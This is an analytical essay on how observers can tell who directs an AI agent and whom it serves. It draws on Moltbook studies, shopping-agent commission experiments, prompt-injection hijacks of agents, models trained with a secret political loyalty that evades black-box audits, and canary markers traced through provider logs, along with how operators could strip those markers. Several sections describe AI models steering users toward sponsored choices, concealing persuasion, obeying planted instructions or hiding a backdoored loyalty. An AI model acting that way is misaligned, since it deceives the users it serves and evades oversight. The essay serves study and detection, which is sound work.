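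Li interprets the lack of a relationship between timing and content as independence. The two signals may capture different kinds of human involvement, since an owner can order regular advertisements or occasional philosophy. But this result could also mean that one signal does not measure human involvement at all, just as unrelated readings from two thermometers in the same room would suggest that one is faulty.

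The failure may lie with the content signal, which relied on simple keyword patterns, so the result does not refute the timing method. But the method lacks a confirmation that the study was designed to find, and the shutdown remains the main evidence for it, as Li acknowledges.

Later in the study, Li grouped posts by meaning and found that the agents with irregular timing were concentrated in groups of spam. One group held 118 identical posts that began "Karma for Karma", all from agents with very irregular timing. Someone presumably wrote the text and chose to flood the site with it, but people usually use a script to repeat a post that many times, so the uneven timing does not show that a person triggered each one.

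### Regular agents that follow orders

A steady schedule is good evidence that software is posting, but it doesn't show that the software chose what to post. Suppose an owner writes 42 advertisements and tells an agent to publish one every four hours for a week. The CoV is zero, so Li's method would classify the agent as autonomous, but all 42 posts are directed acts because the owner wrote them. Li notes that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts and argues that this would limit their flexibility, but that limit would hardly matter to an advertiser.

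The four very active accounts show the difference between automation and autonomy on a larger scale. They wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February, which made up about a third of all the comments collected up to that date. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person was running them all with a script, but concedes that their wording, which was more varied than that of ordinary accounts, counts against a single operator. Whether there was one operator or several, the mechanical timing led Li to suspect a person's plan here, whereas in the main method regular timing is a sign that no person was involved.

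Very fast activity has the same limitation. Lewis describes an agent called eudaemon_0 that published two comments of more than 700 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. She concludes that no human puppeteer could have kept up its pace. That rules out someone typing the comments, but not someone choosing the subject. The agent wrote mostly about how agents can trust one another, and its regular job was to build a security tool of that kind for its owner. It may have picked the subject because of that work, or the owner may have asked for posts that would interest potential users. (A 59-hour record of activity raises the same question in a later case, in which an agent attacked a software maintainer.)

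### Reacting too fast for a person

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from a single post whether a person directed it, but they make an exception for very fast posts. Suppose an earthquake strikes at noon and an agent posts about it 20 seconds later. If a person would need at least a minute to hear the news and write an instruction, the agent probably reacted on its own. A post an hour later would be ambiguous, because it could have come from the agent's next scheduled check or from an owner who had just read the news.

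A fast reaction shows that nobody dictated the post after the event. The owner could still have given an order in advance, such as "post about every earthquake as soon as you hear of one", which sets the subject but leaves the wording to the agent.

Moltbook has many fast replies, but most are less informative than their speed suggests. According to *Form Without Function*, half of all first comments arrived within about 55 seconds of the post, and a tenth within six seconds. A comment can only pass the earthquake test if it responds to something its author could not have known beforehand. "Great point, follow me for more" fits under any post, so an owner could have written it days earlier. Comments on Moltbook shared very few words with the posts they answered (the paper gives two figures, 0.69% and 3.2%). A short reply never shares much vocabulary with a long post, but the figures suggest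 that many comments were generic. A quick reply that takes up a specific detail of the post is more informative.

### Leaked instructions

A post that begins "Here is the announcement you asked me to write" would obviously reveal that someone had requested it. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents, about half of everything on Moltbook in its first 12 days, for text patterns that might reveal an operator's involvement. They found private information in 26.8% of the posts.

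The patterns found in 26.8% of posts cover passwords, locations and details of the operator's identity, so a match doesn't mean that a person ordered the post. An agent can mention where its owner lives while writing about a subject it chose. Such a post helps to identify the owner, as do the disclosures that Luo and colleagues counted, but it is much weaker evidence of direction than a stray piece of an instruction. Another 22.3% of posts contained signs that the agent was easily influenced, such as deference to authority. Those signs suggest that somebody could steer the agent, but they don't show that anybody did.

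### What groups of agents can show

Comparing thousands of agents can reveal differences that can't be seen in a single post. Zerhoudi and colleagues scored every agent on karma (Moltbook's reputation points), a verified email address, a proven link to an owner, and its ratios of followers to accounts followed and of comments to posts. They compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%.

| Measure | High-scoring agents | Low-scoring agents |
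|---|---|---|
| One-off participation | 0.178 | 0.524 |
| Spread across communities | 0.740 | 0.241 |
| Burstiness of timing | −0.024 | −0.329 |
| Consistency of style | 0.430 | 0.548 |

With about 18,750 agents in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation. For a measure that runs from 0 to 1, the Hoeffding bound, which the researchers cite, limits the probability that a group's average is off by more than ε:

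probability ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of agents. For n = 18,750 and ε = 0.02, the limit is less than one in a million. But the formula assumes that the agents are independent, and they are not if one person configured a batch of them. The scores also include karma and the comment ratio, which depend on how an agent behaves, so we should expect some difference in behaviour between the groups.

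The groups differ, but nobody knows which one contains more directed posts. A verified email address may belong to an owner who dictates everything or to one who set the agent up properly and left it alone. If the timing scores use the usual definition of burstiness, (CoV − 1)/(CoV + 1), they correspond to a CoV of about 0.95 for the high-scoring group and 0.50 for the low-scoring one. On Li's scale, the agents with the best-documented owners would look less autonomous. That could be because their owners prompt them more, or because they respond more to other agents.

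Group data could show how common direction is if researchers knew how often a test errs. Let d be the share of agents that people direct, h the share of directed agents that the test flags, and f the share of undirected agents that it flags by mistake. Then

share flagged = d × h + (1 − d) × f

Li flagged 54.8% of the classifiable agents for irregular timing. If the timing method catches 80% of directed agents and wrongly flags 30% of the others, the true share of directed agents is about 50%. If it wrongly flags half of the others, the true share is only 16%. These rates are hypothetical because nobody has measured the real ones in the kind of controlled experiment that Li suggests. Until someone does, the 54.8% should be read as the share of agents with irregular timing, not as an estimate of the share that people directed.

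### The dispute over what anyone can know

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation, analysed about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. According to Li, it concluded that attribution between human-written and AI-generated content was "fundamentally ambiguous". Li objects that the institute treated a difficulty as a conclusion, and maintains that the right tools can solve the problem.

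Timing analysis has not solved the problem of telling whether a person directed an act, given the doubts about the shutdown and the thresholds. Later studies of Moltbook have mostly been cautious. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) states that its data cannot show whether an agent is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. *When Agents Talk* (2026) says that people typically configure and oversee the agents, but does not try to separate the posts people ordered from the rest.

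The institute's judgement of "fundamentally ambiguous" is close to right for most posts, which neither contain a leaked instruction nor give a specific reply within two seconds. It is too strong for posts with either clue.

An observer can also ask the owner, if the owner can be found. About 97% of the agents in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* displayed an owner's X handle. In August 2026 the researchers looked up the handles of 1,494 agents whose owners they hoped to contact, and 14% no longer led to a live account. They found a usable email address for the owners of only 58 agents, could reach the owners of another 1,180 only by direct message on X, and had no way to contact the owners of the remaining 256. An owner who answers may have forgotten what they told the agent, or may not want to admit to an embarrassing order.

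## Testing whose interests the agent serves

An agent's owner can honestly report what they told it to do, but may not know whose interests it served. The traveller who paid $450 instead of $425 never learned of the platform's deal with the seller, and her purchase record would not reveal it. To find out, an observer has to see how the agent behaves when the best choice for the traveller is not the best choice for the platform.

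### When both parties want the same thing

Suppose the cheapest flight also earns the platform the highest commission. An agent will buy it whether it serves the traveller or the platform, so the purchase has a likelihood ratio of 1. A thousand more purchases like it would still have a combined ratio of 1.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests language models with a standard economic model of advice. An adviser knows the true value of something, ω, between 0 and 1, and sends a message about it to a customer who cannot check. The customer wants to act on ω, but the adviser gains most if the customer acts on ω + b, so b measures the gap between their interests. If a hotel's quality is 0.5 and b is 0.2, the adviser wants the customer to treat it as 0.7, and so has a reason to exaggerate. If b is 0, a selfish adviser has no reason to report anything but 0.5, which is also what an honest one would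 report.

A tester who controls b can raise it and see whether the agent's advice changes. An outsider cannot do this on a live platform but may sometimes be able to observe a similar change. For example, if the platform's deal with a seller ends in June and the agent stops buying that seller's more expensive tickets that month, the deal was probably the reason. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because prices or the agent's model may have changed in the same month.

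### The guarantee test

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a definition of intention. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had the other action also been guaranteed to cause that outcome.

They give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the insurance pays $20,000 and the garage was worth $15,000, so the fire leaves Bob $5,000 better off. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would gain $20,000 by leaving the garage alone and would no longer want the fire. He therefore intended to get the money. But if Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, Bob would still gain $5,000 by burning the garage and nothing by leaving it alone, so he would still set the fire. He therefore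 did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew that he would.

In symbols, let a be the action the agent took, a′ an alternative, o the outcome and U the value of the result to the agent. The agent intended o if, for some a′,

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with o guaranteed]

where E stands for the average over whatever the agent is unsure of. An agent can also act for several outcomes at once, like someone who gives to charity to help people, impress friends and reduce a tax bill. Guaranteeing one of these might not stop the donation, so the full definition looks for the smallest set of outcomes that would stop it if someone guaranteed them all.

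An observer usually can't see U, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that needs only behaviour. If M is the situation and Γ(M) is how the agent behaves in it, the agent acted for o if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with o guaranteed)

Researchers have applied this test to an AI agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so nobody could tell whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route.

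The behavioural version matches the definition only if the agent always picks the best action in every altered situation, and language models do not. They can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester should run each version of the prompt several times and compare how often each response occurs.

The guarantee may also change more than the tester intended. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Naming the explosive probably made the model recognise the danger, or give it more weight. Taken literally, though, the test would imply that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user about explosives. Similarly, telling a shopping agent that "the commission is guaranteed" might make it behave better simply because someone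 mentioned commissions. It is safer to change the fee in the data the agent normally reads.

### Four versions of one purchase

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a particular pair of headphones, which shops A and B both sell with the same delivery time. A tester edits the product data so that A charges either the same as B or $20 more, and pays the platform either nothing or a flat $5 commission. B pays nothing. The commission is flat because a percentage would rise with the price, making it harder to separate the effect of the commission from that of the price. The tester runs each of the four versions 100 times.

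The table gives invented results for four kinds of agent, as the percentage of runs in which the agent buys from A.

| Agent | Same price, no commission | A dearer, no commission | Same price, A pays commission | A dearer, A pays commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the user | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Serves the user but breaks ties for the platform | 50 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| Favours the platform at the user's expense | 50 | 5 | 95 | 60 |
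| Serves only the platform | 50 | 50 | 95 | 95 |

The agent that favours the platform only to break ties costs the user nothing, though B may have grounds for complaint. The agent that favours the platform at the user's expense looks loyal as long as A pays no commission. When A is more expensive, the commission raises how often the agent chooses it from 5% to 60%. This costs the user an average of $11 per purchase (55% of $20) and earns the platform $2.75.

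The tester can now apply the guarantee test by making B pay $5 as well, so that the platform gets its fee either way. If the agent goes from choosing the more expensive A 60% of the time back to about 5%, it had been choosing A for the fee. If it still chooses A about 60% of the time, something else led it to do so, such as a "partner" label beside A's name.

That second possibility is realistic. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that six leading models from three providers were highly susceptible to nudges, which are design features, such as default options, that influence a choice without changing what is on offer. Letting the models reason for longer mostly changed which nudges worked. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that AI shopping agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of a list. The tester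 should therefore keep the page's design the same in all four versions and randomly swap the positions of A and B.

With 100 runs per version, the margin of error on the 55-point difference is about 11 points. Detecting a smaller effect would take more runs. If the commission raised the rate of choosing A only from 5% to 12%, the margin would be nearly 8 points, so the tester could not be confident that it had any effect. With 500 runs per version, the margin would fall to about 3.4 points.

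### Why the same choices can fit different goals

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that nobody can recover an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assuming something about how rational it is. They treat behaviour, π, as the product of a goal, R, and a planner, p, which is the agent's way of turning goals into actions:

π = p(R)

An observer sees only π, and many pairs of planner and goal produce it. The agent that buys the more expensive headphones 60% of the time could be a competent agent that wants the platform to earn commission. It could also be an agent that wants the platform to earn nothing but always does the opposite of what would achieve this. Or it could have no goal and follow a fixed rule. Each explanation fits all four columns of the table and would fit any further experiment, because π includes the agent's response to every change a tester might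 make. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some absurd pairs are about as simple as the sensible one.

In practice, people infer each other's aims by assuming that others are roughly competent, and few would take the perverse agent seriously. A more realistic alternative is a biased agent, which might be trying to serve its user but overvalue anything with a "partner" label. A tester can partly check for this by telling the agent to minimise the price. If it then finds the cheaper shop in 99 runs out of 100, it is able to compare prices, but it may still compare them less carefully when nobody has told it to minimise the price.

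### Predicting the agent in new conditions

Someone who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict its choices in a new setting, because they don't know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much the agent's observed behaviour narrows the range of choices it might make there. They assume that the agent always chooses what it believes to be best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where people observed it.

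In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure is good in 40% of the patients. In these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure good.

For the 40% whose blood pressure was good anyway, the advantage of treatment 1 is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once a drug has improved their blood pressure. The AI might believe that treatment 1 would work for all of them and treatment 0 for none, or the reverse. The overall advantage that it sees in treatment 1 could therefore be anything from

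0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

The range includes both negative and positive values, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. If a share q of the earlier patients already met the new condition, the observer can rule out one treatment only if the known advantage of the other exceeds 1 − q.

So the shopping agent's good conduct with a $5 commission doesn't guarantee good conduct with a $500 one. If the tester has never seen a large commission, q is 0 and the observations don't rule out any choice the agent might make when offered one. The tester can fix this by repeating the test with large commissions.

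### Agents with a commercial sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models in the role of the traveller's booking agent. A system prompt from a travel company encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random in each trial so that a model's brand preferences would not distort the results.

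Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. It also varied the commission and the user's wealth separately for one of the OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo. The table shows how often that model recommended the sponsored flight in 100 trials of each combination.

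| Commission | User has $500 | User has $5,000 | User has $50,000 | User has $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 5 percentage points, and not always upwards, while the user's wealth changed it by nearly 80 points. The size of the commission hardly mattered, but the company had a sponsor in every cell, so the grid cannot show how much the sponsorship itself mattered or establish that the model ignored the company's interests. The model apparently followed the company's suggestion when it judged that the user could afford to.

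A test on the other OpenAI model, gpt-4o, is more informative about whom it served. The model recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time by default, 47% when Maier and colleagues told it to serve only the company, and 26% when they told it to serve only the customer. Its default behaviour was therefore much closer to its behaviour when told to serve the company. But a single sponsored recommendation is weak evidence that the model serves the company, since gpt-4o was only about 1.8 times as likely to make one when told to serve only the company as when told to serve only the customer.

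Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models, so the models had not simply failed to notice the price. Despite the paper's title, the table may not account for most of the drop. Asking the model only to pick the cheapest acceptable flight and not discuss sponsorship reduced the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%, respectively.

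These percentages also depend on which judge classifies the replies. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three AI judges, which counted 47%, 65% and 71% of them as recommending the sponsored flight. A tester who looks at completed purchases avoids this problem, because the order shows which ticket the agent bought.

An agent can also steer its user by how it describes an offer. In a simulation in *TourMart* (Liu, 2026), one language model wrote sales messages for a travel company that earned commission, and another played the traveller. The same traveller then considered the same offer with a plain factual description. Across 143 such pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points, or 11 extra acceptances. With a different model as the traveller, the rise was 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant, but a larger sample of 270 pairs showed a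 significant rise of 3.0 points.

The sales message was both commercially motivated and more persuasive than a list of facts, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. A message written purely to please the traveller might also have raised acceptance. Liu also selected offers that the traveller could easily have accepted or rejected, so the effect on ordinary bookings is probably smaller.

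Human customers' impressions are a poor substitute for a controlled test, because customers rarely notice the steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an ebook with either a search engine or an AI agent. They made a random fifth of the books sponsored, so people unaffected by promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants chose one 22.4% of the time with the search engine and 61.2% of the time with the AI agent. When the researchers told the model to hide what it was doing, participants' accuracy at detecting it was below 10%.

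### Hijacked agents

An outsider can hijack an agent by putting instructions in content it reads, such as a web page or an email. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), outside content can redirect a benign agent's help towards another business's goal without changing any facts about the products or giving the agent new permissions. Checking the facts on the page would therefore not reveal the redirection.

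The natural test is to change what the agent reads. Suppose an agent books the Hotel Azul in 70% of runs when it reads the hotel's page, and in 20% when it reads a rewritten page with the same prices, photographs and facts. The original wording then caused the difference. Enthusiastic advertising could have the same effect, so this does not prove that the page hijacked the agent. Text that only software would notice, or that gives the agent orders, would be much stronger evidence of a hijack.

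The test can also help clear the owner. If an agent sends abusive messages only after reading a certain document, the owner probably did not order them. The document's author is an obvious suspect, although a rival could also have planted the instructions to embarrass the Hotel Azul.

This test requires the agent's settings and a copy of what the agent read at the time, so someone who only receives its messages cannot run it. The owner may not have kept that copy, and a web page the agent read may have changed since or may show different text to different visitors.

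### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to serve a party other than its apparent principal. It is harder to detect than a hijack because there may be no suspicious text to remove.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes models of three sizes trained to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act harmfully. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new test conversations that met the condition, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

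The researchers then tried to detect the loyalty from the models' answers alone. They used five techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its reply for it. They tested each technique 30 times on each model with each of several levels of knowledge:

- When the auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, they detected nothing.
- When they also knew the condition that triggered the loyalty, they still detected nothing, presumably because they had to guess the politician.
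- When they knew the politician but not the condition, the best result on the three main models was 17%, from direct questions to the medium-sized one. Most of the other techniques found it in 10% of attempts or fewer.

Zero detections in 30 attempts is compatible with a true detection rate of almost 10%, so the techniques may still work occasionally. After the researchers checked every detection by hand, there were no false alarms on the original, untrained models.

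False alarms were a serious problem when the auditors knew both the politician and the condition. In that test, an automated auditing program called Petri held 20 conversations with each model. The smallest trained model behaved as if it were loyal in 40% of them, but its untrained version did so in 70%. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 0.57, which means that loyal-looking behaviour was evidence against a secret loyalty in this comparison. A small model that encourages extreme users may simply be bad at refusing harmful requests.

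Swapping the politician separates these explanations better. A model that is bad at refusing should encourage action on behalf of anyone, whereas a loyal one should favour its own politician. In a test of the medium-sized model with the five techniques, the loyal behaviour appeared 18% of the time for its own politician and 4–8% for four others. Swapping the politician follows the same principle as varying the commission while keeping the price fixed.

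But an auditor has to include the right politician and the right condition among those tested. Testing 50 politicians under 40 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, takes 40,000 conversations. An observer who instead waits for the behaviour to appear in ordinary use needs about 43,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, if one conversation in 10,000 meets the condition and the model responds to it 70% of the time. Even if the loyalty is found, the politician may not be responsible, because a supporter or an enemy could have trained the model.

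Someone with access to the training data has a better chance. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were. When 12.5% of the training data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from that part. At 6.25%, three of five did, and at 3.125%, one of three did.

The monitor raised two false alarms each time, flagging about 2% of the harmless conversations. In a real dataset where only one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with that rate would raise about 20 false alarms for every harmful conversation, even if it caught all the harmful ones. Lamerton and Roger treat a single flag as enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable for a small sample but would take a lot of work for a dataset of millions. They also warn that attackers may be able to write training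 data that looks harmless.

### Hidden-role games

In most real cases, nobody confirms whom the agent served. Games with secret roles reveal the answer, so researchers can use them to measure how well players infer hidden allegiances. In *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), language models play Undercover-V. Five of the six players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one, such as "apple". Nobody is told who the spy is, so even the spy has to work it out. Each player describes their word in a sentence without lying, and then the players vote to eliminate someone. The spy wins if they survive until only two players remain or if three votes in a row are tied.

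If the players eliminated someone at random each time, the spy would survive with probability

5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3

The most successful type of spy, which used a program for checking logical proofs, won an average of 17.08% of games, while the simplest type won about 9.6%. The other players therefore identified the spy much more often than they would have by chance, even though the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two from Mistral) are now several generations old.

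The description "it is a fruit" fits both words, so it doesn't reveal which one a player has, just as buying the cheapest flight doesn't reveal whom an agent serves when that flight also pays the highest commission. "It is yellow and you peel it" is revealing because it fits a banana but not an apple. The rules encourage revealing descriptions, because overly vague ones may attract suspicion. A disloyal agent in the real world is under no such pressure and can behave well whenever its conduct might reveal whom it serves.

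The players also know that exactly one of the six is the spy. Secretly disloyal agents may be much rarer than one in six, and if so, equally revealing conduct would leave much more doubt about whether an agent is disloyal.

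## Tracing the agent to an account with planted markers and provider logs

Most of these tests require control over the agent or its surroundings. The shopkeeper from the earlier example, whom a stranger's agent keeps pestering, controls neither. She can only read its messages and reply. But if the agent uses a commercial model, its harness passes her replies to the model's provider, which logs them under an account. She could therefore include a marker in a reply, and the provider could later search its logs for it.

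*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a tracing method. The method answers the second of the five questions at the start, namely what account the agent ran under.

### Two halves of the evidence

The shopkeeper can see what the agent wrote, when it wrote, and which address or profile sent the message, but not which company's model the agent uses, let alone which of that company's customers is responsible.

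The provider, by contrast, records the input and output text of each call to the model, along with the time, the account and the session (one run of the agent, such as a single conversation). But it cannot see what the harness does with the text. A message that torments the shopkeeper may look like any of the thousands of sales letters that customers' agents wrote in the same minute.

Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. Their example is the 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Its source became clear only when Hugging Face's investigation was linked to a separate one at OpenAI. They accept that investigators can already bridge the gap in a single case by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. But they worry that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, while one operator can run many agents at once.

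### Planting a marker

A canary is a marker that somebody plants in content the agent will read, so that the provider can find the marker in its logs. Suppose the shopkeeper complains to the messaging service the agent uses, and the service's abuse team takes up the case. The protocol then has four steps.

1. The team replies to the agent from the shopkeeper's account and includes a canary, such as a made-up order number.
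2. It notes when the agent read the reply, say at 14:03, and picks a short window around that time, say 14:01 to 14:05. The margin allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
3. It sends the canary and the window to every provider that takes part. Each provider searches the sessions that were active during those four minutes.
4. A provider that finds matches ranks them. It can warn the account's owner or suspend the account, or it can return the list to the team for further investigation.

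The short window keeps the search small, because the provider only has to check the sessions that were active at 14:03 rather than every session it has stored. The provider also runs the search itself, so the abuse team does not see unrelated customers' conversations.

An agent that accepts no replies is harder to mark. Investigators have to guess where it will go next and leave a canary there, with a sensor that records when something reads it. For example, if the agent is working through a company's staff directory in alphabetical order, they could mark the profile of an employee it hasn't reached yet. If another agent reads the marked profile, the sensor will record its visit and the provider will find the wrong account. This is an exception to the claim by Chocron and colleagues that a wrong guess can lose a match but cannot create a false one.

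### Exact text and meaning

The order number is a lexical canary, an exact string that the provider can find with an ordinary text search. A random code of ten letters and digits has 36¹⁰ (about 3.7 quadrillion) possible values, so it will almost never appear in another session by chance.

The provider can find the code only if it reaches the model unchanged. An agent that talks on the phone may transcribe the code incorrectly. A browsing agent may summarise a page before passing it to the model, and an agent with a long history may replace old messages with a shorter version. A dishonest operator can also reword everything on purpose.

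For these situations, Chocron and colleagues propose semantic canaries, properties of the content that survive rewording. An angry reply is usually still angry when paraphrased, and a page about a local charity is still about a charity. The provider looks for these properties with a classifier.

A single property, such as an angry tone, can't identify anyone because many people's messages share it. The investigators therefore list fairly common properties, secretly choose k at random, and write content that has all k. The provider declares a match if it finds at least m of the k in a session. For conversations, Chocron and colleagues used a list of 30 writing patterns. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of them, so an operator who has seen the whole list still doesn't know which five to remove.

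If m equals k, the provider misses the agent whenever even one property gets lost. With a lower m, the provider can still find the agent after some losses, but more unrelated sessions match by accident.

### How well the markers worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on conversations, web pages and hacking agents. They generated the conversations with a small language model and took the web pages from a public archive. The hacking agent had to find hidden codes on 15 practice websites with deliberate security flaws.

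When nothing filtered the agent's input, the researchers recovered every reference code they had put into a conversation and every random identifier they had planted on the practice websites. Ordinary processing of web pages removed some codes. The published chart shows only the top eight of 30 codes. Simple text-extraction tools kept almost all of those eight, and each got through more than 60% of the time when a language model did the extraction.

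The results for semantic canaries depended on the settings. The last three rows of the table use stricter ones.

| Type of session | Planted (k) | Required (m) | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking agent | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Web pages | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Conversations | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
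| Hacking agent | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

The false-match rates for web pages and conversations are fairly precise because they come from about 200,000 unmarked pages and 180,000 unmarked conversations. Real conversations may be more varied than artificial ones, though. The hacking results rest on very little data. The 96.4% is 27 of 28 sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 82%, and the false-match rate comes from only 150 sessions.

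In the web and hacking results, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge. A longer text gives the classifier more chances to find any property, so some of the apparent success may be due to length. Long unmarked pages may match by mistake more often than the table suggests.

### Operators who rewrite what the agent reads

An operator who wants to avoid detection can have software rewrite everything before it reaches the model. General rephrasing removes exact codes but had much less effect on semantic canaries. At the first three settings in the table, it reduced their recovery by less than four percentage points for web pages and hacking sessions, and by about 13 points for conversations.

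Rewriting was more effective when done by someone who knew the list of possible properties. It removed most of the matches for conversations and about a quarter of those for the hacking agent, but still made little difference for web pages, which repeat their subject in headings, menus and body text.

This kind of rewriting also removes information the agent needs. In separate runs, it cut the hacking agent's solve rate by more than half. In conversations, it doubled the length of messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers. The researchers measured these effects at different settings from those used for the recovery rates above, so the results don't show how much performance an operator would lose to avoid each match.

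An operator could instead make the agent abandon any conversation that might contain a canary. At the stricter setting, if the operator didn't know which properties the investigators chose, the agent would also have to abandon 84% of unmarked conversations. That would ruin most businesses, but a spammer who can contact millions of people for almost nothing might accept it.

### What a match proves

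Suppose 10,000 conversations are active in the search window, and one of them is the pestering agent's. With five properties planted and three required, the provider has a 96.4% chance of finding the right session. But 1.5% of the others match too, which is about 150 innocent sessions. The probability that any particular match is the right one is

0.964 / (0.964 + 150) ≈ 0.6%

With nine markers planted and six required for a match, the chance of finding the agent falls to 79% and the number of false matches to about 20. Each match then has about a 4% chance of being the right account, which is still far too low to justify accusing anyone.

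The team can improve on this by sending a second reply with a new random set of properties. If the two rounds are independent, the results multiply:

expected false matches = 10,000 × 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.04

recovery = 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 62%

A session that matches both times has about a 94% chance of being the agent's (0.62 divided by 0.66). But requiring both matches means the provider misses the agent 38% of the time.

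The rounds may not be independent, though. Some long conversations probably contain so many of the 30 properties that they match almost any selection. If a session that has matched once by mistake has a 10% chance of matching again, instead of 0.2%, about two innocent sessions will match in both rounds and the 94% falls to 24%.

The provider could check for this by also searching for sets of properties that nobody planted. A session that often matches those decoys is probably long or varied. Chocron and colleagues ran a similar test by searching marked conversations for the wrong set of properties. With nine properties planted and five required for a match, only 1.9% of the conversations matched.

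A further problem arises if the agent starts a new session between the rounds. The provider can then check only whether the same account matched twice, and this is weak evidence if the account is large. A company with 500 of the 10,000 sessions has a probability of

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of at least one false match in a round, and about 40% of a false match in both. For a customer with a single session in each round, the corresponding figure is 0.0004%.

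These calculations also assume that the operator doesn't rewrite the agent's input. When the input was rewritten based on the known list, recovery with nine planted properties was only 47% if the provider required four of them. Recovery would be lower if the provider required six.

Exact codes avoid nearly all of these accidental matches. But finding a code shows only that the marked text reached a model under that account, and it may have got there innocently. The shopkeeper might paste the exchange into a chatbot to ask what she should do, and the provider would then find the order number under her name. The rest of her conversation would probably clear her, but the provider would have to read it before suspending her account.

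### When the account belongs to someone else

Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may not belong to the agent's principal. In the holiday example, the provider's log would show the travel company's account, and only the travel company's records could identify the traveller. If the travel company bought its access from a reseller, investigators might also have to ask the reseller.

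An agent that runs on its operator's own computers has no outside provider whose logs can be searched, so a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Suppose that 70% of agents like this one use a provider that takes part in the search, and that the search finds 79% of those agents. Ignoring false matches, the search will find nothing about 45% of the time. In about two-thirds of those cases the agent doesn't use a participating provider, and in the rest the search missed it.

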